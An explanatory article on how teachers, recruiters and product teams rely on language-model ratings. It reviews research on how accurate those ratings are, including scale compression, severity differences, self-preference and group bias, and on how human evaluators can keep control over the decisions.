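# Relying on AI ratings in grading, hiring and product evaluation, and keeping human judgment in control

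## AI ratings, human evaluators and the question of deference

An AI rating is a score, rank, grade or accept/reject recommendation that an AI system gives to a piece of work, a person or a product. Such ratings are older than chatbots, but large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text that answer typed requests in prose) have made them very easy to get. Anyone using ChatGPT can ask it for a mark out of thirty. The evaluator is the person who makes or signs the decision that the rating informs, such as a teacher, a recruiter or a product manager. An evaluator defers to a rating by giving it more weight than their own judgment. Whether they should do so depends on the accuracy of the rating, their own accuracy and the consequences of the decision, all of which vary considerably between schools, employers and product teams.

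Keswick School, in the north-west of England, gives its teachers a tool called AutoMarker. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the school's notice about the tools its staff use, teachers upload images of pupils' work along with the mark scheme (a rubric setting out what earns each score), and the software returns draft feedback and suggested marks. The teacher reviews these suggestions and is responsible for the mark the pupil receives.

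*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) gives the best detailed account of AI ratings in hiring, based on interviews with 22 recruiting professionals in the United States about their use of generative AI. One of them asks ChatGPT for a percentage match between each resume and the job description, which is enough to rank the applicants. Another, a chief executive, was reluctant to hire an applicant who already knew someone on her staff. After ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who then did well on the take-home assessments, she hired the applicant.

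The product case is an invented company that makes bicycle lights. It has three designs for a new model and money to build one prototype. A team member gives a language model the three descriptions and a year of customer complaints, and asks it to score each design out of ten. The designs score 8, 6 and 5, and the team's favourite is the one that scored 5. Product evaluation here means judging a product, prototype or early-stage idea for purchase, launch or funding, so it also covers an office manager comparing software packages and an investor reading pitches.

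### Two meanings of being biased toward AI

A critic who calls one of these evaluators "biased toward AI" could mean that she gives the AI rating more weight than her own because it is more accurate, or that she gives it more weight than its accuracy warrants. Only the second is a mistake, but people often confuse the two.

A teacher would give an essay 14 out of 30, but an AI tool suggests 18. She has a record of forty earlier essays that she, the tool and senior examiners all marked. The examiners' marks are the criterion, meaning the outcome or expert judgment used to decide whether a rating is right. The tool's marks differed from the examiners' by 2 on average, and hers differed by 4. She settles on 17, moving three of the four marks between her first rating and the tool's. Her weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first rating and the advice that the person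 moves, is therefore 75%. Given that record, and with nothing unusual about this essay, the move is reasonable. If the record were reversed, with the tool off by 4 and the teacher by 2, moving to 17 would be an error of judgment, even if the examiners would also have given this essay a 17.

An observer who saw only the numbers 14, 18 and 17 could not tell which kind of deference had taken place, because the two versions differ only in the accuracy record. The evidence from hiring has a similar limit. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she does not have to double-check her AI filter. Another said that she can "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants whom an AI agent has approved. The researchers treat such remarks as evidence that recruiters have ceded control while believing they still hold it, and that seems a fair description. But interviews with recruiters cannot establish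 whether they were also wrong to defer, because that depends on how the approved and rejected applicants would have performed in the job.

Some arguments for deferring to AI ratings rest on a suspected fault in the human judge. According to EdExec's *Yorkshire School Trials AI to Mark Exams Amid Workload and Cost Concerns*, Wensleydale School is trying out AI marking of mock exams in subjects with longer written answers. Its headteacher, Julia Polley, argues that the technology can reduce the personal bias that arises when teachers know the pupils they assess. That is a claim about accuracy, and a school could check it by comparing both sets of marks with those of an examiner who has never met the pupils. The chief executive in the hiring example similarly thought it "very important" that ChatGPT was "not biased", but there bias means unfair treatment of a group or a person, and her confidence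 looks less secure. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) cites studies that found systematic racial bias and gendered associations in several language models used to screen resumes. Believing that an AI is neutral does not by itself justify giving its rating extra weight.

### Four terms for getting the weight right or wrong

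Automation bias is following automated advice, or failing to look beyond it, when available evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describes both forms in older work on aviation and monitoring tasks, where people acted on wrong advice from automated systems and missed problems that the systems had failed to flag. In a classroom, a teacher might confirm a low mark although she can see that the last page of the essay wasn't uploaded, or miss a copied paragraph because the software raised no warning. People may do this because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the system's judgment is better than their own. Bengio and colleagues add that the strength of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Experiments on deference have tried to separate these causes.

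Algorithm aversion is giving algorithmic advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. The teacher with the good tool would show it if she stuck at 14 because she dislikes the idea of a machine reading essays. Recruiters told Surati and colleagues that they fall back on "gut instinct" and on their feel for a team's culture, which they believe AI cannot know. This is algorithm aversion only if an AI rating would predict who does well in the team better than their instinct does. Nobody can establish algorithm aversion or automation bias without the accuracy figures.

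Anchoring is different in kind because it requires no opinion about the machine. A person who has already seen a number tends to give one closer to it. A teacher who would have given a 14 may give a 16 after glimpsing the tool's 18, even though she fully intended to ignore it. If the tool is good, this may even bring her mark closer to the examiners'. But she did not choose how much weight to give the tool's rating, and may not know that she gave it any.

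Appropriate reliance means following AI ratings when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. An evaluator must therefore be able to tell good ratings from bad ones, which is harder than choosing a sensible average weight for them. If a screening tool rates 100 applicants as suitable or unsuitable and gets 80 of them right, a recruiter who accepts every rating is also right 80 times. A recruiter who overturns 20 ratings at random to show independence will, on average, spoil 16 correct ones and fix 4 wrong ones, leaving her right 68 times. An override, meaning a human decision that departs from the AI rating, improves the result only when it draws on something the tool missed or got wrong.

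### Three arrangements

A person may make a decision without seeing an AI rating, or with one, as the teachers at Keswick School do. The AI's score may also take effect without anyone judging the case.

Human examiners still do most exam marking in England without AI. Ofqual (2026), the qualifications regulator, notes that students currently expect trained human examiners to mark their exams. It says that using AI as the sole means of awarding marks breaches its regulations, which require human judgment. For everyday schoolwork, government guidance allows teachers to use AI to speed up marking, provided that they limit it to "low-stakes" work and always check the results, according to the BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says*. Keswick School has a similar rule, barring AI-generated grades from summative reports (those that sum up a pupil's attainment) unless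 a person has checked them.

These boundaries are less clear in practice. A writing assessment that Schools Week covered falls somewhere between a person using an AI rating to decide and the rating determining the result. The organisers, Christodoulou and Wheadon, recommend that people make 10% of the judgments and AI the other 90%. In one school with 269 pupils in year 7 (aged 11 and 12), a head of department spent an hour and 12 minutes on the exercise, or about 16 seconds per pupil. The organisers regard this as enough to validate the remaining AI decisions, but concede that the technology still has flaws and is prone to hallucinations (making things up). The human evaluator here is checking the tool more than she is marking each essay. That may be a good use of her time, but it is a different job from the one the Keswick notice describes.

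In hiring, it is even harder to distinguish using an AI rating from deferring to it. The recruiter who almost blindly advances the approved 15% says she still feels in control, because she is responsible and the bot does only what she tells it. Although she formally makes the decision, in practice the rating determines who reaches the interview unless somebody reviews the applicants the agent did not approve. The same applies to any ranked list with a cut-off. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe hiring systems that combine resume parsers, matching algorithms, ranking algorithms and filtering thresholds, often from different vendors. A recruiter who reads only the names above the threshold exercises no judgment over the other applicants.

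Recruiters who score every candidate by hand, without looking at an AI rating, may still be applying standards that a language model wrote. A director of recruitment told Surati and colleagues that his firm does not use AI to make "real decisions in hiring". But he also said that Gemini, Google's language model, transcribes the conversation with the hiring manager and sorts it into themes, which the firm turns into interview questions and rubrics with little further work. The researchers call generative AI an "invisible architect" for this reason.

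### What would show that a rating was wrong

The usual criterion for essays is the mark that experienced examiners would give. A school can obtain it within days by asking an expert to mark a sample without seeing the tool's scores, and can repeat this whenever it likes. But examiners disagree with each other, and a tool that matched them perfectly would also reproduce their faults.

For applicants, the criterion is later job performance, which takes months or years to observe and can be observed only for the people who were hired. If an employer interviews the 15 applicants with the highest AI ratings out of 100 and hires three, it will eventually learn how those three perform, but not how the 85 it turned away without an interview would have performed, including any whom the tool wrongly marked down. Mistaken approvals are therefore easier to discover than mistaken rejections, and a tool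 can look better than it is. In the meantime, employers have to rely on partial signs. Some of the recruiters in the interviews pointed to high turnover among poorly matched hires, for instance, though people leave jobs for many other reasons.

AI ratings of products can be checked against sales or user satisfaction, or against financial returns if the decision was about funding. As in hiring, there is no evidence about the rejected options, because a design that nobody builds never sells. The results are also noisier than in hiring. Price, advertising and launch timing all affect sales, so the failure of the bicycle light that scored 8 would not prove that the score was wrong. A product team may also launch only a handful of products a year, whereas a teacher grades hundreds of essays. A record like the forty essays that made the teacher's deference reasonable is therefore fairly easy to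 assemble in a school. In a personnel department it would be slow to build and incomplete, and many product teams could hardly obtain one at all. Good results for AI ratings of essays are not a substitute for such a record in hiring or product evaluation.

### How common the practice is

The best figures are for schools. The widest survey is reported in *Teaching for today's world*, by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Lower secondary teachers in some fifty education systems took part in 2024, and those who had used AI in the past year reported whether they used it to assess or mark student work. The OECD's country notes on France and Korea show how widely the answers vary. For England, the Department for Education's *School and college voice* (2026) covers just under 500 primary teachers and just under 500 secondary teachers, surveyed in December 2025.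 The nearest equivalent for the United States is a media poll of 545 teachers, the *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), which the commercial research firm Ipsos conducted in April and May 2026.

| Survey and group | Have used AI in their work | Of those, have used it for marking or the nearest category | Rough share of all teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, average | 36% | 26% | 9% |
| OECD, France | 14% | 24% | 3% |
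| OECD, Korea | 43% | 31% | 13% |
| Department for Education, primary | 82% | 8% | 7% |
| Department for Education, secondary | 78% | 34% | 27% |
| Ipsos, US school teachers | 62% | 15% | 9% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, and the rows are not strictly comparable. The OECD's definition of AI covers more than generative AI. The English category is "assessments, plagiarism checks, marking and feedback", so a teacher who has used ChatGPT only to write a quiz might tick it. The 27% is therefore best read as an upper limit for AI marking in secondary schools. The American question combines grading with written feedback, so some of the 9% may never have asked AI for a mark. With those cautions, AI marking looks like a minority practice everywhere in the table, and far less common than using AI to plan lessons or make classroom materials.

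American teachers who use AI for grading are largely working out the rules for themselves. In *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, Ash and Senseman report that 58% of the 2,069 public school teachers Gallup surveyed in February and March 2026 had no guidance, formal or informal, on using AI for grading and feedback. Among teachers with guidance, 36% said it encouraged the practice, 10% said it discouraged it, and 54% said it did neither.

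The use of AI ratings in hiring is much harder to measure. Sharma and Molamohammadi report over 250 commercial AI tools for human resources, but that figure does not show how many employers rely on a score. Surati and colleagues specifically sought recruiters who already used generative AI, so their interviews cannot show how common such reliance is either. Use in product evaluation is even harder to measure, because a team can ask a general chatbot to score a design, and counts of specialised tools would miss this. Figures for general AI use at work are a poor substitute. Among the American teachers, 62% had used AI in their work, but only about one in seven of those had used it for grading or feedback, and there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio among recruiters or product managers.

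## How a language model rates work, and how well its ratings match experts'

A language model rates work the same way it writes a poem or an email, with no separate component for rating. It continues the text it is given one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a number), and the rating is whatever number appears in the continuation.

### From prompt to score

A prompt is the text given to a language model. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) gave each model the essay question, the rubric, the range of permitted scores and the student's essay, and asked for a score with a short explanation. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) studied two computer-science exams and also supplied a model answer, marking guidelines and the marks available for each part of the answer. Their prompts were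 about 22,000 characters long. A teacher may paste in only the essay and ask for a mark out of thirty, in which case the score depends on standards the model learned in training.

Small changes in the wording of a model's instructions can greatly change its ratings. When Habibullah and colleagues added an instruction to "never give partial credit" for code that did not run correctly, two of the three models they tested with it gave zero to at least 90% of the students.

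Given the prompt, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose a team asks the model to rate a product from 1 to 5 with a single digit. The model might put 5% on 2, 55% on 3, 35% on 4 and 5% on 5. The software then picks the rating at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a 3 one time and a 4 the next, and someone who sees only the 3 does not learn that a 4 was also fairly likely.

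A setting called temperature controls how much the draw varies. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the probabilities as they are. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to add up to 100%, which in this example raises the chance of a 3 from 55% to 70%. At 0, it always takes the most probable digit. Users can also draw several ratings and average them, but this reduces only random error. If the model puts too little probability on 5 for excellent work, the average will still be too low.

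Reasons that a model writes before its rating can change the rating, because the model generates text based on what it has already written as well as on the prompt. Reasons written after the rating cannot have influenced it, even if they read like an explanation. Habibullah and colleagues found that switching on "thinking", which makes a model write intermediate text before its answer, closed about three-quarters of the accuracy gap between one of Google's cheaper Gemini models and the best model in their study.

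The reasons a model gives usually match its scores. Mathew and colleagues found more praise in the feedback on essays that a model had scored highly and more criticism for those it had scored low. But under the harsh instructions in the computer-science study, the explanation sometimes contradicted the score. Habibullah and colleagues checked two sets of results by hand and found that, of the scripts given a zero, 20% in one set and 43% in the other had an explanation that itemised partial credit. A teacher who reads the explanation would catch that mistake, but she would also have to read the essay to catch a wrong score with a matching explanation.

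### How to measure agreement

Exact agreement is the share of items on which the tool and the expert give the same score. It is easy to understand, but it treats small and large disagreements the same. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. It ignores any constant difference between the two sets.

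Quadratic weighted kappa, the usual statistic in research on essay scoring, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. It then compares the total with the disagreement that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Oᵢⱼ is the share of essays that the examiner scored i and the tool scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if their scores were unrelated, which is the share the examiner scored i multiplied by the share the tool scored j. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

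Suppose an examiner and three hypothetical tools each score the same five essays from 1 to 6. The severe tool always scores one point below the examiner, the cautious tool gives scores near the middle of the scale, and the erratic tool matches the examiner on every essay except the best one.

| | Examiner | Severe tool | Cautious tool | Erratic tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
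| Essay 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Essay 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Essay 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Essay 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Exact agreement | | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Average error | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Kappa | | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The squared differences for the cautious tool are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.8. Pairing each of the examiner's five scores with each of the tool's five scores gives 25 pairs, whose squared differences average 2.4. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.8/2.4, or 0.67.

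A vendor could truthfully advertise that the erratic tool agrees with examiners 80% of the time, even though it gave the best essay the lowest mark. The severe tool's scores never match the examiner's, but adding one point to each would make them all match. The average error is nearly the same for all three tools.

The same conflict between measures occurs in real marking. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had several models mark about 28 scripts from an undergraduate mathematics exam, first with a strict prompt and then with one that gave generous partial credit. With the generous prompt, the average error of Gemini 3.1 Pro's total scores fell from 12.7 points to 8.0, but their correlation with the instructor's totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. The scores were closer to the instructor's on average but a poorer guide to which students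 had done better. With so few scripts, the drop in correlation could be partly chance, but a small average error is not enough for a teacher who cares about the order of the students.

### Essays and exam scripts

The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a test of three leading systems, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 761 psychology essays that students at three English universities submitted for their degrees between 2022 and 2025. The researchers compared the systems' marks with the official marks after moderation. They tried prompts ranging from a single sentence to a full rubric with the expected spread of marks, used a fifth of the essays to choose the best prompt for each model, and then applied that prompt to all the essays.

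British universities sort marks out of 100 into five classes, from a first down to a fail. The AI put 63% of the Cambridge essays in the right class, 53% of the Nottingham essays and 35% of the Manchester Metropolitan essays. The three rates average about half, but the rate across all 761 essays is nearer 44% because 456 of them came from Manchester Metropolitan.

The researchers suspect that the differences reflect the range of marks, which was narrowest at Cambridge. If so, the 63% is weaker evidence that the AI can judge essays, because a tool that gave every essay the most common class would also often match the examiners where most essays fall in that class. The university does not report how often two of its examiners would have agreed on the class, so the results do not show how far the AI fell short of a second human marker.

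Mathew and colleagues compared the models' agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with each other. Two people had scored each of 3,352 essays by school students in grades 7 to 10 (roughly ages 12 to 16), and the kappa between them was 0.72. None of the six GPT and Llama models had a kappa above 0.30 with either person. On average, the two human scores differed by 7% to 9% of the scale, while the models' scores differed from the human scores by 16% to 57%. Some models ranked the essays better than their kappas suggest. On the longer of the two school tasks, Llama 3 had a kappa of 0.30 with one rater but a correlation of 0.57, so part of its disagreement came from how it used the scale.

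Those models were mostly old or small by 2026 standards, and Mathew and colleagues used them without training them for the task. But the newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5 mini's kappas on the school essays were between 0.12 and 0.17, well above GPT-3.5's but below those of the older Llama 2 and Llama 3. Adding two marked examples to the prompt sometimes helped a little.

A smaller study, co-written by a Cardiff University statistician, also found poor agreement. According to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026), two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 undergraduate bioscience essays against seven criteria, using four kinds of prompt. One AI mark differed from the human mark by 40 points out of 100. The overall marks were fairly close on average, but the marks for individual criteria were often far apart, and errors in opposite directions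 partly cancelled out in the total. A teacher who checks only the total could therefore pass on misleading advice about a student's argument or use of evidence.

AI marking did much better in the two computer-science exams. In computer vision, two human graders independently marked each of 570 scripts, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The best AI grader differed from the average of the two by 1.64 points. This comparison favors the AI because averaging two graders cancels some of their individual errors, so Habibullah and colleagues also ran a fairer test that treated the AI as a third grader. In that test, three of the six best combinations of model and prompt did better than a human grader, and the other three did about as well. On the second exam, in machine learning, with 1,038 scripts, the best model's error was again smaller than the difference between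 the human graders.

The task probably explains more of this contrast than the model does. The same preview version of Gemini 3 Flash was the best grader in computer vision but fell short on the psychology essays. The exam graders had a model answer and a list of points for each step, and an argumentative essay has no equivalent. When Habibullah and colleagues removed the model answer from a cheaper Gemini model's prompt, its marks went from 1.8 points too low on average to 3.3 points too high.

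However, the human figure of 2.61 depends on which graders are compared. Ten pairs of graders shared the scripts, and their average disagreement ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points. A tool that matched the typical pair would still be much less consistent than the most consistent pair.

### Applicants and employees

Nobody can score applicants on how they will perform in a future job, so researchers have built test cases with known right answers. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AI to write a resume for each of 186 real job advertisements that met exactly the required qualifications. They made weaker versions by deleting one, two or three of those qualifications, and stronger versions by adding qualifications the advertisement listed as preferred. Nine models compared the resumes in pairs and could choose one or declare a tie.

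When the resumes differed by a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 87% to 93% of pairs and GPT-5 in 83% to 90%, depending on which AI had written the resumes. GPT-4o mini chose the better one in only 50% to 59%. When the resumes differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 chose the better one at least 98% of the time. Close cases matter most for a popular vacancy, where many applicants have similar qualifications.

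For most models, the typical mistake was to declare a tie when one applicant was clearly better. A recruiter who sees a tie can read both resumes herself, but a tool that has to rank everyone won't alert her to do so. Most models also picked a winner in more than 10% of pairs where the applicants were equally qualified, sometimes citing "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same.

These figures are probably optimistic. Accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points when Castleman and colleagues used real resumes from an online forum. The test was also relatively easy, since recognising that an applicant has more of the advertised qualifications is easier than predicting who will do well in the job. Castleman and colleagues did not use recruiters' decisions as the criterion because recruiters also make mistakes and have biases. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether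 a recruiter would have done better on the same pairs.

*When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) compares how accurately GPT-5-mini and human supervisors rate people already at work. It uses an earlier experiment in which online workers copied text from 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page. Supervisors saw a worker's result on one random page, along with the average and spread for all workers, and estimated the worker's score out of 100. GPT-5-mini later made the same estimates from the same information. Its error was about 9 points smaller than the supervisors' when the rating did not determine the worker's bonus. When it did, the gap grew to nearly 13 points, because supervisors raised their ratings by about 10 points and the model did not.

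The model's ratings also accounted well for uncertainty. Suppose a worker copied three of the ten images on a page correctly, when the average worker gets 42.5% right. One page is weak evidence, so the best estimate of the worker's overall accuracy lies between 30% and 42.5%. The formula that Rilke and Sliwka fitted to the model's ratings gives 36%, very close to the ideal statistical estimate.

Employers can't assume that ratings of cover letters will be as accurate. In another part of the study, GPT-5-mini wrote job applications at five levels of quality, and a separate copy of the model rated them on a scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". It gave most of the lowest-level applications a 2 or 3 rather than a 1. Its ratings were more accurate when it saw five applications at once. When Rilke and Sliwka also told it what share belonged in each category, its ratings came close to the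 intended distribution. But an application's "quality" was only the level the model had been asked to write at, and the model was rating its own prose.

### Products

Market researchers often estimate demand by asking a panel of consumers how likely they are to buy a product. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could stand in for the panel. Across 57 surveys, a total of 9,300 American respondents had rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy proposed personal care products. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each received the same product descriptions and played the part of these respondents, using details such as age and income.

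The paper names no funder. A large personal care company supplied the surveys, and its authors work for Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs, a consultancy. Both employers could profit from a cheap substitute for consumer panels, so an independent replication would be useful.

When Maier and colleagues asked for a single digit, the models nearly always answered 3, whereas most of the consumers had answered 4 or 5. The models' occasional 2s and 4s were still useful for predicting which products people preferred. As a benchmark, the researchers split each human panel in half and calculated the correlation between the two halves' average ratings across the 57 products. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's ratings was about 80% as high.

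A less direct method did better. The model first wrote a sentence or two about whether it would buy the product. Another program converted that text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured its similarity to five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. Suppose the similarities were 0.50, 0.52, 0.56, 0.62 and 0.60. Subtracting the smallest leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10, and dividing by their total gives probabilities of 0%, 7%, 20%, 40% and 33% for ratings of 1 to 5. The average rating is 4, and the spread preserves the ambiguity in a remark like "I'd probably buy it".

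With GPT-4o, this method reached 90% of the ceiling. The similarity between the AI and human distributions rose from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 means identical. But the researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on new ones.

A tool's scores can look realistic even when it is poor at telling which products people prefer. When Maier and colleagues removed the personal details from the prompt for Gemini, its distribution of ratings matched the human one even more closely, at 0.91. Gemini rated everything highly, as the consumers did, but its ability to tell popular products from unpopular ones fell to 50% of the ceiling.

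The team with three bicycle lights asked for scores directly, which was the weakest method in this study. The scores of 8, 6 and 5 may still put the designs in a useful order, but the team should not read an 8 as a forecast of demand. There is also little reason to assume that results for toothpaste carry over to bicycle lights. Maier and colleagues think the models did well because their training data contained many consumer discussions of oral care, and they expect worse results for products that people discuss less. The study also compared the models' ratings with what people said they would buy, which can differ from what they do buy.

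### Where the errors fall

Many of the errors in these studies are systematic, meaning they recur on the same kinds of work. The most common is a compressed scale, where weak work scores too high and strong work too low. In the University of Cambridge test, every system, on average, marked an essay several points too low if examiners had given it 75, and several points too high if they had given it 50. The Cardiff co-authored study found the same pattern, as did Mathew and colleagues.

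A language model can leave the ends of a rating scale almost unused. FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays* reports an analysis by ETS, an American testing organisation, of 13,121 school essays scored from 1 to 6. Human raters gave a 6 to 732 essays, while GPT-4o gave a 6 to only three. When Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to sort the chief executives of America's 500 largest listed companies into fifths by performance, it placed only 0.2% of them in the bottom fifth.

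Compression does the most harm near a cut score, the score at which the decision changes. A first-class mark starts at 70, so a student whose work examiners gave a 75 can miss a first if the model rates it several points lower. At the low end, a few extra points can turn a fail into a pass.

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models learn to avoid harsh ratings from the text they train on, because people seldom write harsh appraisals. That may explain the ratings of chief executives, but not why GPT-4o gave so few 6s. Alternatively, the models may in effect be hedging by rating close to the middle, as GPT-5-mini rightly did when it was given only one page of a worker's output. But a model marking an essay has the whole text, so if its marks still stay close to the middle, it is probably getting less information out of the essay than an examiner would.

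Severity is a rater's consistent tendency to score the same work lower or higher than other raters do. AI models have differed from human raters in both directions. In the bioscience study, ChatGPT's average marks were higher than the human marks in nearly all conditions. In the ETS analysis, GPT-4o's average was 2.8, against 3.7 for the human raters. A school therefore cannot assume that AI will mark more leniently or more harshly than people do.

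#### Style over substance

All three systems in the Cambridge-led test gave higher marks for length, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences, which often had little to do with academic quality. Mathew and colleagues found that models overrated short, undeveloped school essays, which is compatible with the Cambridge-led result. The short school essays tended to have low human scores, and a tool with a compressed scale raises low scores regardless of how it treats length. The models in that study also took marks off for spelling and punctuation mistakes in essays to which human raters had given full marks. In both studies, the AI seems to have put too much weight on features of the prose that are easy to detect.

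#### A preference for AI-written text

Applicants now use language models to write the resumes that other language models screen. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) collected 2,245 resumes that people had written before language models were common. They had several models rewrite each resume's opening summary from the rest of the resume, then asked each model to choose between its own version and the original.

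Self-preference was measured as the gap between a model's chance of choosing its own version and its chance of choosing the human one. It ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models, even after the researchers allowed for differences in writing quality. At those levels, a model choosing between two equally good versions would pick its own about 84% to 91% of the time. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their resumes with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

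Those figures depend on how well Xu and colleagues separated a preference for AI prose from a preference for clearer writing. They controlled for measurable features of the language and had 18 people compare pairs of resumes without knowing who had written them, but neither check captures quality perfectly. The bias may also be broader than the term "self-preference" implies. GPT-4o strongly preferred its own text to human text but did not consistently prefer it to other models' text, which suggests that it favors AI-written prose in general. Telling the models to ignore who wrote the resume, or adding the votes of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

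Teaching provides similar evidence. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o1 model and nine teaching assistants write feedback on 90 programming answers. The model rated its own feedback higher than the human experts did. But the experts also rated the model's feedback better on average than the assistants', so its high ratings were exaggerated but had some basis.

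#### Differences between groups

In the ETS analysis, GPT-4o scored Asian American students' essays about 1.1 points lower than the human raters did, compared with about 0.9 points lower for white, Black and Hispanic students. Neither the model nor the raters were told the students' ethnicity. The researchers could not explain the extra penalty, but Jill Barshay, who wrote the FutureEd article, wondered whether it was connected to high achievement, since Asian American students had written the strongest essays on average.

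The averages are consistent with that idea. Human raters put Asian American students 0.6 points above the overall mean, and GPT-4o put them 0.4 points above its own. A tool that reproduced only two-thirds of every difference between human scores would produce this gap, and the students would lose marks, even if it did not respond to anything associated with ethnicity. Researchers would need to compare students from different groups whose essays had received the same human score to find out whether this is the whole explanation.

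Earlier studies of resume screening found bias against minority applicants, but some AI screeners now err in the other direction. When Castleman and colleagues made models choose between equally qualified applicants, the models selected white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The pattern weakened or reversed for a sales job that required German. Employers who have read that AI screening favours one group, or that the problem has been fixed, still need to test the particular model on their own vacancies.

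## Why AI tools disagree with each other, and why they share mistakes

Two AI tools may give the same essay different marks for four main reasons. One may score nearly everything lower than the other does. Either may have produced an unusually high or low mark, because models generate their ratings partly at random. The prompts may have differed in wording or scale. Or the company behind one tool may have replaced the model since the teacher last used it. Apart from these reasons, the tools may disagree on that particular essay, as two examiners might.

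How severely a tool grades doesn't change a correlation, as the previous section showed, but it can decide who passes. Suppose one tool gives five students' essays 52, 55, 58, 64 and 71, and another gives them 42, 45, 48, 54 and 61. Both tools rank the students in the same order, but with a pass mark of 50, all five pass under the first tool and only two pass under the second.

### Severity in essay marking

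*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, provides the most detailed measurements. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 2,377 essays, three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam marked from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 were English essays from a public research collection. Sunkavalli set the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, though no outside body confirmed the date of that plan. The study included no models from OpenAI or Google.

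On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a gap of 219 points. Yet all twelve models had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, so a school choosing a tool by correlation would have seen little difference between them. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual markers. The websites may have been generous, so it is uncertain whether Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points too harsh, but the gap between the models would be the same either way.

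Two trained people had scored each of the English essays, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale. Among the eleven models, the gap between the highest and lowest averages was 15% to 33% of the scale. Having more models than people exaggerates this contrast, but even on a measure that allows for this, how harshly they scored varied 8 to 15 times as much among the models as between the people.

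A smaller, peer-reviewed study found a similar spread between models, but its human raters differed more than the pairs who scored Sunkavalli's English essays. *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2026) compared ten models with two certified examiners on 120 pieces of writing by 30 American college students learning Chinese, scored from 0 to 6. The detailed scores are in the preprint, *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2025). Across the four tasks, the average overall score was 2.5 from Gemini 2.0 and 3.6 from ChatGPT 3.5, a difference of 18% of the scale. The two examiners averaged 3.5 and 3.9, a difference of 7%.

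Jiao and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to rank the models, but their results suggest that a tool's severity can vary between tasks. On one email-writing task, ChatGPT 3.5 gave the highest average of any rater, human or AI, while on a second email task its average was close to the lowest. Sunkavalli found that asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones also changed some models' severity, by up to 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores, or roughly 140 points. A school that has measured a tool's severity on one assignment therefore can't assume it will be the same on the next.

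### Random draws, wording and scale

Because each model scored each Brazilian essay three times, Sunkavalli could separate severity from random variation. The standard deviation was about 64 points for severity, 59 for differences over particular essays, and 43 for random variation. Even if a school corrected perfectly for severity, the largest of the three, its tools would still disagree considerably about individual students.

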